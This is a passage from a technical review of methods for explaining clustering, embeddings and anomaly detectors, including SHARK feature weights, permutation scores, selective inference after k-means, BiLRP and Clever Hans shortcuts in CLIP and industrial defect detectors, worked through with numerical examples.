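Dispersions of 1 and 4 have reciprocals of 1 and 1/4, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. SHARK recalculates the weights after every round of assigning cases and moving centres. The Shapley axioms justify $D_j$ as a feature's share of the clustering objective, but they do not imply that its weight should be proportional to $1/D_j$ rather than, say, $1/D_j^2$.

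Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim also claim too much for this rule. In the example, the weighted objective is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, the harmonic mean of the dispersions, while equal weights give their ordinary average, 2.5. The harmonic mean of unequal positive numbers is always below their average, so the reduction they present as guaranteed would also occur with random noise or a useless grouping.

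The proof that SHARK always stops assumes that the rule's weights minimise the objective for the current grouping. At these dispersions they give an objective of 1.6, but weights of 1 and 0 would give 1. An update can even raise the objective, as it would here from 1.3 to 1.6 if the previous weights were 0.9 and 0.1. The rule instead minimises $\sum_j w_j^2D_j$, and LW-k-means gives weights in the same proportions when $\lambda$ is 0 and its exponent is 2.

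A SHARK weight is meaningful only together with the scale of its feature. Doubling all of a feature's values quadruples its dispersion and cuts its weight to a quarter relative to the other weights. The weighted distances keep the same proportions, so the scaling affects the final grouping only through the first round, when all the weights are equal.

### SHARK's test results

Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim generated 600 datasets with bell-shaped clusters, then added one column of uniform random noise for every two original columns. They gave every algorithm the correct number of clusters and measured agreement with the true groups by the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. The table shows three of their twelve configurations. K-means++ is ordinary k-means with better-chosen starting centres.

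| Data | k-means++ | FWSA | LW-k-means | SHARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 features, 5 clusters | 0.783 | 0.483 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| with 5 noise features | 0.061 | 0.496 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 20 features, 20 clusters | 0.914 | 0.909 | 0.905 | 0.911 |
| with 10 noise features | 0.017 | 0.912 | 0.891 | 0.917 |
| 50 features, 50 clusters | 0.969 | 0.919 | 0.887 | 0.922 |
| with 25 noise features | 0.034 | 0.928 | 0.922 | 0.969 |

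SHARK came first or tied for first in all twelve noisy configurations, but part of the collapse of k-means++ may come from the range scaling. A uniform noise feature has a variance of 1/12 of its squared range. A thousand draws from a normal distribution, like the values of a real feature, usually span about 6.5 standard deviations, so their variance is only about 1/42 of the squared range. Range scaling therefore gave each noise column roughly three times the influence of a real feature. FWSA was run on z-scores because it did much worse with range scaling, but k-means++ was run on range-scaled data.

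The gains were less consistent on seven real datasets without added noise. SHARK was best or joint best on three, including one where its score of 0.065 was barely better than chance. On a wine dataset, it scored 0.822, while k-means++ scored 0.897.

### Shuffling a feature and counting the moves

Many analysts already have a clustering and want to know which features it depends on. In 2021, Ellis and colleagues proposed global permutation percent change (G2PC), a version of permutation importance for this purpose. The analyst shuffles one feature's values across cases, reassigns each case to one of the existing clusters, and calculates the percentage of cases that change cluster.

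Suppose visits alone divide the shop's customers into two equal groups. Shuffling visits gives half the customers a value from the other group, so the score is 50%. If the groups contain 90% and 10% of customers, the expected score is 18% (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), even though visits still determine every customer's group.

In *Algorithm-Agnostic Interpretations for Clustering*, the basis of the FACT methods, Scholbeck, Funk and Casalicchio (2022) let the analyst choose how to measure the change in cluster assignments when a feature is shuffled. In one simulation, they made a cluster of 60 cases and three clusters of 20, with the first feature defining three of the four. G2PC, the percentage of cases that change cluster, was about 42% for both features. They then used the F1 score, which is 1 if a cluster keeps all its members and gains no others, and averaged it over clusters. The average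 was 0.43 after shuffling the first feature and 0.64 after shuffling the second, and the lower score means that the first feature is more important. They conclude that G2PC misses the important feature. I think the two measures explain different quantities, because G2PC counts every case equally and the averaged F1 score counts every cluster equally.

They also tested the scores on 569 breast tissue samples with 30 features. Clustering with all the features matched the diagnosis for 92% of samples. Reclustering with only the four most important features matched it for 89%, compared with 52% for the four least important. Here the scores did identify features sufficient to recover most of the grouping.

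Shuffling one column at a time can still miss redundant features. Suppose three columns are identical, with one group of customers at (0, 0, 0) and the other at (10, 10, 10). Changing one column moves a customer from (0, 0, 0) to (10, 0, 0), at a squared distance of 100 from the old centre and 200 from the other. No customer changes cluster, so all three features score zero. Shuffling the three columns together would reveal their importance, and Scholbeck and colleagues allow this, but the analyst has to know which columns to combine. They also warn that reassigning altered cases to the old clusters does not necessarily predict how the altered data would be grouped in a new clustering.

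### Rewriting k-means as a neural network

Permutation scores describe the clustering as a whole or one cluster at a time. To explain one customer's assignment, Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, divide up the margin by which the customer's own centre is the nearest. For own centre $\mu_c$ and another centre $\mu_k$, the margin in squared distance is

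$$\|x - \mu_k\|^2 - \|x - \mu_c\|^2 = 2(\mu_c - \mu_k)\cdot x + \|\mu_k\|^2 - \|\mu_c\|^2$$

The squares of $x$ cancel, so a single linear unit can compute each comparison. A second layer takes the smallest margin, or a smooth approximation to it. The network makes the same assignments as k-means without any retraining, and layer-wise relevance propagation can then attribute the margin to the features. *Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States of the S&P 500* (2022) applies the method to stock market data and notes that each cluster needs a separate network.

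The scores depend on the baseline. Suppose a customer is at (3, 4) in scaled units of visits and spending, with their own centre at (6, 4) and the other at (0, 0). The distances are 3 and 5, as in the shop example at the start, so the squared margin is 25 − 9 = 16. On visits, the customer is equally far from both centres, so the whole margin comes from spending. The linear unit calculates the margin as 12 × 3 + 8 × 4 − 52 = 16. The simplest propagation rule measures from zero, so it gives 36 to visits, 32 to spending and −52 to the constant. Measuring from the midpoint between the centres gives 0 to visits and 16 to spending. Kauffmann and colleagues acknowledge that zero can be a poor reference point and describe rules that use closer ones.

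The method was tested on handwritten digits, with one fixed cluster per digit. In a deletion test, it beat two gradient methods but did worse than Integrated Gradients and one other method. Those last two had an advantage because the test replaced pixels with values from the reference image they use.

In a second experiment, they clustered messages from 20 newsgroups. The clusters matched the newsgroups poorly, with a purity of 45%, but the words the method highlighted often made sense. For example, it highlighted "evidence" in two messages from different newsgroups that shared a cluster. They treat such explanations as support for the clustering. But the explanations show at most that some assignments are plausible, because a reader can find a sensible theme in a few selected messages under many different groupings.

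### Trees and other classifiers that imitate a clustering

A decision tree can describe clusters in rules such as "fewer than five visits a month". *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) reviews two earlier approaches. One builds a tree for each cluster after the clustering is finished. The other uses the leaves of a tree as the clusters, which makes the rules exact but produces a different clustering from the one k-means would have found.

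A decision tree that imitates k-means may have to be large or inaccurate, because k-means can separate clusters with a diagonal line, while each split in an ordinary tree uses only one feature. For example, six customers described by two features might form one cluster at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3) and another at (5, 5), (2, 5) and (5, 2). Of all groupings into two clusters, this one has the smallest total squared distance to the cluster means, 24. No single threshold on either feature separates these clusters. The best tree with one leaf per cluster misplaces one customer and raises the total by 22%, to 29.25. A tree with three leaves reproduces the clusters exactly, but needs two rules to describe the first cluster.

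A common alternative is to train a more flexible classifier, called a surrogate, to predict the cluster labels and then apply SHAP to it. *An interpretable clustering approach to safety climate analysis* (2023) applied SHAP to the results of five clustering algorithms on survey data about drivers. For k-means, the two most important features were disapproval of cellphone use and delivery limits. For DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions, the top features instead included supervisors' promotion of care. The rankings may differ because the groupings differ, but the classifier can also affect them.

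Even when a surrogate model reproduces every cluster label, its SHAP values can misrepresent how the clustering uses the features. Suppose k-means groups customers by visits and spending into two clusters, centered at (0, 0) and (10, 10). A decision tree can reproduce every label by checking only whether visits exceed 5, so SHAP gives visits all the credit and spending none. But k-means uses both features. For a customer at (0, 0), the squared distance to the other cluster's center is 200, and each feature contributes 100. Raising that customer's spending to 11 would move them to the other cluster, since the squared distances to the two centers would be 121 and 101, but it wouldn't change the tree's prediction. A random forest would probably divide the credit more evenly because different trees would split on different features, but the division would still depend on how the forest chooses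 its splits.

### Testing groups with the features that made them

Feature scores can describe a clustering correctly even if the data contain no groups. Suppose we take 100 draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and split them at zero. The two halves average about 0.8 and −0.8, a difference of 1.6. The standard deviation within each half is only about 0.6, so with 50 cases per half, the standard error of the difference is 0.12 and the t statistic is about 13. Statisticians usually treat anything above 2 as evidence of a difference. A surrogate tree would predict the groups with 100% accuracy, and shuffling the feature would move about half of the cases to the other group. All of these results follow from how we split the data.

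Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, explain that an ordinary test is valid only for groups chosen independently of the data. Biologists often break this rule when identifying cell types, because they cluster cells by gene activity and then test which genes differ between the clusters. Seurat, a leading program for this work, warns users to interpret such p-values cautiously. When Chen and Witten ran k-means on 2,000 simulated datasets with no true groups, the ordinary p-values were far too small.

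Splitting the data does not solve the problem. Suppose we find the cut at zero in one sample and then apply it to 100 new draws. The new draws were not used to choose the cut, but their values still determine which side they fall on, so the difference in group means is again about 1.6 and the t statistic about 13. Chen and Witten found the same failure when they clustered half the data and gave each remaining case the label of its nearest neighbours.

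Their solution is to calculate the p-value only over datasets that would have produced the same clusters:

1. Measure the distance between the two cluster centres.
2. Move the two clusters closer together or farther apart, keeping everything else fixed, and find the distances at which k-means still returns the same clusters.
3. Assume that the true averages are equal, and calculate the probability of a distance at least as large as the observed one, among only the distances found in step 2.

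In the example with 100 draws, suppose the standard deviation is known to be 1, so the standard error of the difference is 0.2. An observed difference of 1.6 is eight standard errors, which would be overwhelming evidence of a real difference if the groups had been chosen in advance. But if the draw nearest to the cut is 0.0125 away, moving each half toward the other by that amount brings that draw to the cut. The groups therefore stay the same only for differences above 1.575. The p-value is the probability, if there is no real difference, of observing a difference of at least 1.6 given that it is at least 1.575. This is about 0.37, so the test gives no evidence of separate groups.

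The test can still detect real differences. Chen and Witten give an example with three true groups, where two cluster centres are 4.37 apart and k-means returns the same clusters for any distance above 3.59. If both clusters have ten cases, the ordinary p-value is about $2 \times 10^{-21}$ and the valid one is about $2 \times 10^{-7}$. (They also require every intermediate step of k-means to be the same, which makes the calculation manageable.)

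*Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (Chen and Gao, 2023) extends the method to individual features, which is closer to what a feature score is meant to measure. In its simulation, 150 cases had ten correlated features, and only the first and last truly differed between groups. After k-means, features 2 to 8 often differed noticeably between clusters as well. Across 1,500 datasets, the ordinary test produced p-values that were much too small for these features, while the new test's p-values were evenly spread between 0 and 1, as they should be when there is no difference. *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) extends the approach to more than two clusters at once, for analysts who deliberately start with too many clusters and then test whether any of them differ.

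These tests assume independent cases with normally distributed noise of known variance. Customer spending is usually skewed, so the guarantee may not hold. A small p-value also does not prove that there are distinct types of customer. If customers' underlying spending varies smoothly from low to high, the averages of the lower and upper halves still differ, and a test with enough data should detect this even though no natural boundary separates them.

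### Weights that reinforce the first grouping

Learning the weights adds another circularity, because the weights depend on the grouping and the grouping depends on the weights. Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim say that SHARK's weights describe relevance to the current grouping. Suppose the shop has four equally large groups of customers around the corners of a square, at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), each with a variance of 0.04 in both features. If we ask for two clusters, the first grouping may separate low visits from high visits, depending on the starting centres. The variance within clusters is then 0.04 for visits and 0.29 for spending, so SHARK gives visits a weight of 0.88 and spending 0.12. This makes the next round even more likely to divide the customers by visits. If the first grouping separates them by spending, the weights are reversed. Both results are stable, and in both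 the weights make one of two equally informative features look almost irrelevant.

In *Refining Filter Global Feature Weighting for Fully-Unsupervised Clustering*, Galis and Onchis (2025) cluster the data, train a random forest as a surrogate to predict the cluster labels, and then cluster again with each feature weighted by its mean absolute SHAP value. This sometimes improved agreement with the true labels, though only from 0.075 to 0.096 for k-means on a dataset of vehicle silhouettes. The method had no way to tell a good first grouping from a bad one without the true labels.

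Their results also show that better-separated clusters are not always more accurate. The Calinski–Harabasz index measures separation by comparing the spread between clusters with the spread within them. On the Iris dataset of flowers, one combination of SHAP with another weighting method reached an index of 9,259, but its agreement with the true species was only 0.273. Another weighting and clustering method had an index of 1,023 and an agreement of 0.732. Giving more weight to the features that separated the first clusters can make a second clustering along those features look cleaner without making it more accurate.

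### What repeated runs and held-out data can repair

Repeated runs from different starting centres would expose the problem with the four groups of customers, because visits would get the high weight in some runs and spending in others. Resampling the customers can show whether a result depends on a few of them. Analysts should compare the groupings as well as the weights, and they need a sensible benchmark for similarity. On 2,000 malware samples with 67 features, Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim found that SHARK's weights had a median cosine similarity of 0.6 to 0.7 between runs for larger numbers of clusters, and called the weights stable. But weights are never negative, and two unrelated lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. A similarity of 0.6 is therefore not obviously high, although the right benchmark for SHARK depends on how unequal its weights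 are.

Stability cannot show that groups exist. If we drew another 100 values from the same normal distribution and reran k-means, the cut would usually be close to zero again. This would confirm only that the algorithm behaves consistently on data of this shape.

Held-out cases show whether a surrogate reproduces the clustering's labels on customers it did not train on, but not whether it uses the same features as the clustering. Testing that requires interventions, such as raising one customer's spending and running both models again. As the cut at zero showed, new cases labelled by their own feature values cannot validate the groups.

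A held-out variable is more informative. The shop could cluster customers on this year's visits and spending, then check whether the groups predict who cancels their account next year. If they do, the grouping is useful beyond the data that produced it. However, if spending is related to cancelling, even an arbitrary division of one continuous population would predict cancellation to some extent. The shop should therefore also test whether the groups improve predictions made directly from visits and spending. If they don't, the clusters may still be a convenient summary, but their ability to predict cancellation is no reason to think they are distinct kinds of customer.

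## How are embeddings and anomaly scores explained without labels?

Many unsupervised models produce an embedding for each input, often a list of several hundred numbers, which other programs use to search, compare or classify. There is no obvious number to divide among the features, because the numbers in an embedding don't stand for named quantities. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, contrast this with a prostate cancer model that has two outputs, the probability of death with treatment and without it. A doctor can ask for an explanation of either output, or of the difference between them, which is the effect of the treatment.

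Explaining each number separately would give hundreds of sets of scores for one input, and the scores would depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Suppose a model turns two features into the embedding

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_2$$

The input (2, 1) has the embedding (3, 1), and $h_2$ depends only on the second feature. We can rotate the axes:

$$h_1^* = 0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2, \qquad h_2^* = -0.8h_1 + 0.6h_2$$

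The embedding is now (2.6, −1.8). A rotation preserves every length, distance and inner product (the sum of the products of corresponding numbers), so a program that uses only these would work as before. But the second number is now $-0.8x_1 - 0.2x_2$, and with a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions for that number change from (0, 1) to (−1.6, −0.2).

### Explaining one embedding

Crabbé and van der Schaar keep the embedding of the original input fixed, vary a copy of the input, and explain the inner product of the two embeddings:

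$$g_x(\tilde{x}) = f(x) \cdot f(\tilde{x})$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the original input and $\tilde{x}$ is the copy. Because $g_x$ is a single number, the analyst can apply SHAP, Integrated Gradients or any other method that satisfies linearity. In the example, $g_x(\tilde{x}) = 3(\tilde{x}_1 + \tilde{x}_2) + \tilde{x}_2 = 3\tilde{x}_1 + 4\tilde{x}_2$, so the two features of the input (2, 1) get attributions of 6 and 4. These add up to 10, the squared length of the embedding, and are the same on the rotated axes. If the underlying method is complete, the attributions add up to the squared length minus a baseline value.

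This is equivalent to explaining each number in the embedding separately, multiplying its scores by that number, and adding the results. Here that gives 3 × (2, 1) + 1 × (0, 1) = (6, 4). A zero in the embedding therefore contributes nothing, and the analyst only has to explain one output.

Explaining the inner product is still a choice, and the attributions depend on where the embedding has its origin. Suppose we subtract 3 from $h_1$ for every input. All distances stay the same, so k-means would find the same clusters. But the embedding of (2, 1) becomes (0, 1) and the attributions become 0 and 1, so the first feature's share drops from 60% to zero. The method therefore suits embeddings that later programs compare by inner product. If they use distances, one can first subtract the baseline's embedding from both embeddings, which gives attributions of 6 and 4 wherever the origin is.

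Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the scores on three encoders, for handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and small photographs. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels or time steps with baseline values and measured how far the embedding moved. It moved much farther than when they replaced random ones, and the label-free version of Integrated Gradients did best on all three encoders. This is a deletion test, with the weaknesses described earlier. Also, a large shift in the embedding doesn't mean a later classifier would change its prediction.

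Crabbé and van der Schaar also compared encoders trained on the same digits for different tasks: reconstructing images, removing noise, filling in missing parts, and classifying. The correlations between the encoders' attribution maps ranged from 0.31 to 0.44. The classifier's maps differed from the others about as much as those differed from each other, so learning from labels did not produce a distinctive kind of map. The researchers conclude that the tasks do not produce interchangeable representations. Retraining can also change attributions, so the correlation between two encoders trained on the same task would be a useful benchmark for these figures.

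### Explaining why two inputs are similar

Search engines and recommendation systems use embeddings to decide which items are alike. The similarity of two inputs depends on both of them, so it is natural to divide it among pairs of features, one from each input. Let the second input be (1, 2), with the embedding (3, 2). Its inner product with (3, 1) is 11, which divides as follows:

| | Second input, $x'_1 = 1$ | Second input, $x'_2 = 2$ |
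|---|---|---|
| First input, $x_1 = 2$ | 2 | 4 |
| First input, $x_2 = 1$ | 1 | 4 |

Each entry is the product of the two feature values and a number that measures how similarly the features affect the embedding. The 4 in the top row comes from two different features that both raise $h_1$, so a high value of the first feature in one input partly matches a high value of the second feature in the other. A list with one score per feature would not show this match between different features.

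Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, extended this calculation to neural networks under the name BiLRP. Passing relevance back between all pairs of units would take too much memory, but they showed that one can instead run ordinary layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) on each number in each embedding and multiply the results:

$$R_{ii'} = \sum_m \text{LRP}_i(f_m, x)\ \text{LRP}_{i'}(f_m, x')$$

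In the example, LRP gives $h_1$ scores of (2, 1) in the first input and (1, 2) in the second, and gives $h_2$ scores of (0, 1) and (0, 2). Multiplying and adding these reproduces the table. For a ReLU network without constant terms, the pair scores always add up to the similarity. In such a network, if the two inputs are identical and both methods use LRP, the pair scores in each row add up to the label-free score from the previous method.

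The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes an alternative that averages gradients as Integrated Gradients does and then multiplies in the same way. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) applies BiLRP to text, using special propagation rules for transformers, and notes that the method's robustness depends on how reliably LRP works on each number in the embedding.

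Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP by training a network to count the matches between two sequences of six digits, then comparing the pair scores with the true matches. BiLRP's scores were closer to the true matches than those of three simpler methods. Its advantage over the best of them depended on a setting that limits negative scores. They could see which values worked well because the true matches were known, but real similarity models have no such answers to tune the setting on.

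They then applied it to VGG-16, an image classifier whose internal layers can serve as embeddings. For two photographs of animals, the similarity came partly from matching a horse's muzzle to a sheep's head. For faces, similarity at the last layer before the classifier depended on little more than the eyes or nose, while a middle layer matched more of the face. The researchers suspected that the last layer had lost information needed to recognise people, so they trained classifiers on both layers to check. On one set of faces, accuracy was 62% with the middle layer and 19% with the last. On old astronomical illustrations, where the last layer also matched fewer details, accuracy was 98% with the middle layer and 96% with the last. The maps were useful for deciding what to test, but they did not predict how much accuracy would differ between the layers.

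BiLRP also cast doubt on a measure of invariance, meaning how little an embedding changes when an object moves. The measure divides the average similarity of neighbouring video frames by the average similarity of all frames, and it rose from 2.30 at an early layer to 4.00 at the last. In a clip of a soccer player taking a corner kick, a sizable part of the similarity came from the stationary corner flag. Frames can therefore have similar embeddings because the background hasn't moved, even if the model does not recognise the player in a new position.

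### Printed text, logos and people holding fish

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues used BiLRP to look for spurious features in widely used image embeddings. BIFOLD, a Berlin institute where several of them work, reports that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study, but the results below come from the preprint.

Kauffmann and colleagues' first example is PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on radiology images and captions. CLIP learns to give each image an embedding similar to that of its caption. They trained a linear classifier on PubMedCLIP's embeddings to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from two sources. One was a large pre-pandemic collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the other was a mixed collection hosted on GitHub, which supplied all the positive cases.

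The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly, but on the GitHub images its balanced accuracy was 75.2% and its false positive rate was 40%. The GitHub part of the test set had only 25 negative images, ten of which were misclassified, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Even a 20% rate would be a serious problem in a hospital, and it can't be detected from the overall accuracy alone.

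BiLRP showed that much of the similarity between pairs of COVID-positive X-rays came from text-like annotations printed on both. A linear classifier's output can be written as a weighted sum of the new image's similarities to the training images, so similarity based on printed text can affect the diagnosis. LRP maps of the classifier also highlighted annotations. In negative images, these were mostly in the upper right-hand corner and differed between the two sources, NIH and GitHub. Kauffmann and colleagues think the classifier often misclassified GitHub negatives as positive because they lacked the marks it had learned to associate with healthy NIH patients.

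This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by erasing the annotations and rerunning the classifier. The sources probably differ in other ways too, such as the equipment used. Clark and colleagues showed in watermark experiments that LRP can highlight a conspicuous mark whether or not a model has learned to rely on it. They also list novelty at test time as a possible reason for a high score. The maps alone therefore do not prove that the text caused the false alarms.

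The evidence about trucks is stronger because it includes an intervention. Many photographs of garbage trucks in ImageNet, a standard image collection, have a logo in the lower left-hand corner. BiLRP traced CLIP's similarity between two such photographs to the logo. Kauffmann and colleagues trained linear classifiers on several embeddings to distinguish eight kinds of truck, then added a similar logo to every test image. They also trained classifiers for 16 kinds of fish, and tested them separately on images with and without people. The table gives accuracy in percent:

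| Embedding | Trucks | Trucks, all with logo | Fish | Fish, with people | Fish, no people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised network | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

Adding the logo noticeably hurt only the CLIP classifier, whose performance dropped by 4.5 percentage points. On the altered images, 55% of its errors were other kinds of truck misclassified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other embeddings. This confirms the BiLRP explanation, but the small drop also shows that CLIP's embedding contained plenty of other information about trucks.

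SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn without captions. Both make two altered copies of each image, for example by random cropping, and train the network to give the copies similar embeddings. In photographs of people holding fish, BiLRP attributed the similarity between embeddings mainly to the person's body in these two models and to the face in CLIP. None of the three models responded much to the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that SimCLR and Barlow Twins respond to the body because people in the middle of a photograph tend to remain in the cropped copies, and that CLIP responds to the face because faces and text help it match an image to its caption.

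The fish classification test used only images that contained people, with the classes reweighted so that a person no longer indicated certain species. Accuracy fell for every embedding, most of all for Barlow Twins. But the supplement also reports accuracy on images without people, and SimCLR did about as badly on those as on images with people. The supervised network did worse without people than with them. Only Barlow Twins did clearly worse with people than without, so the fish results are weaker evidence of a harmful shortcut than the truck results. The supervised network also had an advantage in both tasks because it had trained on ImageNet with the labels.

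Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these flaws more to the learning methods than to the data. The crops and captions are plausible causes, but the comparison doesn't isolate them, because CLIP also learned from different images than the other two. In the X-ray example, most of the negative training images came from the NIH and all the positive ones came from GitHub. Learning the source of an image would therefore have helped the final classifier fit the training labels, whatever embedding it received.

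For trucks, they tried to repair CLIP itself by removing feature maps at an early layer that responded strongly to text. Removing the five most responsive raised accuracy on images with the logo from 80.5% to 85.0%, without reducing accuracy on the original images. Removing 20 reduced both accuracies to 81.2%. Repairing the embedding benefits every classifier built on it, but a future task, such as sorting photographs of road signs, might need the model to read text.

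### One anomaly score in pixels and in waves

An anomaly detector learns what normal cases look like and gives each new case a score for how unusual it is. The score is already a single number, so the problem of unnamed outputs doesn't arise. The choice of features can still hide a fault. Kauffmann and colleagues demonstrated this with D2Neighbors, a simple detector that stores photographs of normal products and calculates

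$$o(x) = \text{softmin}_j\, \|x - u_j\|^2$$

where $u_j$ is the $j$th stored photograph, and the soft minimum depends mostly on the nearest ones. They tested it on MVTec-AD, a collection of photographs of industrial products with and without defects. They kept the five categories on which the detector seemed to work well: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) first divides the anomaly score among the stored photographs, giving more to nearer ones, and then divides each photograph's share among the pixels in proportion to their squared differences. The resulting maps mostly highlighted the defects, though some of the score came from the background. An inspector could easily have concluded from them that the detector worked for the right reasons.

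The same distance can also be divided among frequencies. The discrete cosine transform writes an image as a sum of wave patterns $v_k$, from broad areas of light and dark down to alternation between neighbouring pixels. The patterns are perpendicular and have length 1, so

$$\|x - u\|^2 = \sum_i (x_i - u_i)^2 = \sum_k \big(v_k \cdot (x - u)\big)^2$$

For example, suppose two neighbouring pixels differ from a stored photograph by 3 and 1. The squared distance is 10, and the pixels contribute 9 and 1. If the same distance is split by waves instead of pixels, the overall change in brightness contributes 8 and the contrast between the pixels contributes 2. Kauffmann and colleagues add this conversion as a "virtual layer", which turns the image into waves and back without changing the detector's output. They found that the unexplained background contributions came mostly from high frequencies,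 which are fine detail such as wood grain, specks on a pill and individual bristles.

A pixel map can hide this. Suppose a photograph of a bottle has 10,000 pixels, and a defect changes ten of them by 1 each. Noise also makes every pixel differ from the nearest stored photograph by about 0.05. The defect contributes 10 × 1² = 10 to the score, and the noise contributes 10,000 × 0.05² = 25. Each defective pixel is 400 times as bright on the map as a noisy one, so the map seems to show only the defect, although noise contributes more than two-thirds of the score. On a frequency plot, the noise adds up in the bands for fine detail and is easy to see.

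If normal bottles score about 25 and this defective one scores 35, the factory might set its threshold at 30. A new program for shrinking photographs might then smooth out the noise in its images, while the stored photographs keep theirs. If the noise in the two was equally strong and unrelated, removing it from one halves its contribution to the score. The defective bottle now scores 22.5 and passes inspection, even though the image is cleaner than before.

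Kauffmann and colleagues tested this kind of change by varying how images were shrunk. They trained and tested the detector on images shrunk by a crude method that keeps one of several neighbouring pixels, then tested it on images shrunk by averaging those pixels. The F1 score, which here combines the share of flagged products that are defective with the share of defects caught, fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects missed rose from 4% to 26%. F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.67 for wood, but only from 0.92 to 0.91 for pills. The F1 score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares features from a neural network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

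How a detector measures distance affects how much noise matters. If our example used absolute differences instead of squares, the noise would contribute 500 and the defect only 10. With fourth powers, the noise would contribute less than 0.1. In the experiment, F1 after the change was 0.74 with absolute differences and 0.83 with fourth powers, so higher powers helped, but less than this simple example suggests.

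To fix this, Kauffmann and colleagues blurred every image before it reached the detector, in both training and use. D2Neighbors then had an F1 score of 0.94 with the old shrinking method and 0.93 with the new one, and PatchCore had 0.97 and 0.96. Blurring removes fine detail and almost eliminated the loss, which supports their diagnosis better than the maps alone could. Blurring might still be a bad choice for a product whose defects are hairline cracks. A new threshold could also recover some of the loss, but the factory would have to know that the scores had changed. In the bottle example, normal bottles would now score about 12.5, so any threshold between that and 22.5 would catch the defect.

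An earlier paper compared the maps with the true locations of defects. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, tested three kinds of detector and subtracted the agreement between map and defect from detection accuracy, with both on a scale from 0 to 100. A high result was supposed to reveal detectors that were right for the wrong reasons:

| Detector | Product | Detection accuracy | Difference |
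|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density (similarity to stored images) | wood | 94.7 | 62.6 |
| Autoencoder (error in reconstructing the image) | bottle | 95.0 | 69.1 |
| One-class network (distance in an embedding) | toothbrush | 96.4 | 76.0 |

They traced the faults to the way each detector works. In images with many pixels, the kernel density detector behaves almost as if it compared each image with the average of all normal ones, so ordinary wood grain affects the score more than small holes do. An autoencoder compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it, and the pixels it reconstructs badly need not be the defective ones. In one image of a bottle, the autoencoder reconstructed a large contamination at the centre better than some harmless details near the edge. The differences in the table are harder to interpret, because each is one kind of measure minus another. Low agreement can also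 mean that the map is unfaithful, or that a few pixels at the edge of a defect are enough to detect it.

### Can a single dimension have a name?

Some models are trained to produce a disentangled embedding, in which each number stands for something a person can name, such as the position or size of an object. Such an embedding would be explainable without inner products, but nobody can confirm from unlabelled data alone that a model has found the right factors.

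Suppose a program draws squares from two independent factors, $z_1$ for position and $z_2$ for size, each with a standard normal distribution. We define two new factors by the rotation used earlier:

$$z_1^* = 0.6z_1 + 0.8z_2, \qquad z_2^* = -0.8z_1 + 0.6z_2$$

The rotated factors are also independent and have standard normal distributions, because the original two form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. A second program that first reverses the rotation and then draws the square produces the same images with the same frequencies. We can't determine which program made the images, however many we have, so the factors are not identifiable. The same argument applies to any continuous independent factors, because we can stretch them into normal ones, rotate them, and reverse the stretching.

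Identifying the factors therefore requires an assumption or further information, such as pairs of images in which only the size has changed. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for directions they can name inside language models, rely on the assumption that only a few factors are active at once. A training method may also favour some axes over others, but those axes won't necessarily match the ones a person has in mind.

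Even if a dimension matches a real factor, its saliency map may not reveal which one. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained 120 variational autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and another 120 on images of simple shapes. These networks compress an image into a few roughly independent numbers. In most of the versions they used, a setting called β controls how strongly training pushes for that independence. They computed a saliency map for each number. If the numbers represented separate parts of the image, a higher β should have made the maps less alike. As β rose, the correlation between maps fell slightly for digits but increased for shapes.

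They also picked the network with the least similar maps for each dataset, which should have been the easiest to interpret. In the network for shapes, the map for one number highlighted the inside of a square in one image and only the edges in a similar image. The maps for several numbers also highlighted the same place. This overlap is likely because position and size are both visible at the edges of a shape, so two numbers can represent different factors while depending on the same pixels. Changing only the size and watching which numbers change would be a better test than comparing maps, but it requires control over the size.

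### Contrastive models that learn from labels

SimCLR is a form of contrastive learning, which moves the embeddings of similar inputs together and those of dissimilar inputs apart. Contrastive learning can also use labels to define which inputs are similar. In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) asked whether using labels this way makes a network easier to explain. They trained image networks on two datasets with two contrastive methods and with cross-entropy, the usual way to train a classifier, and computed attribution maps with Grad-CAM and a related method.

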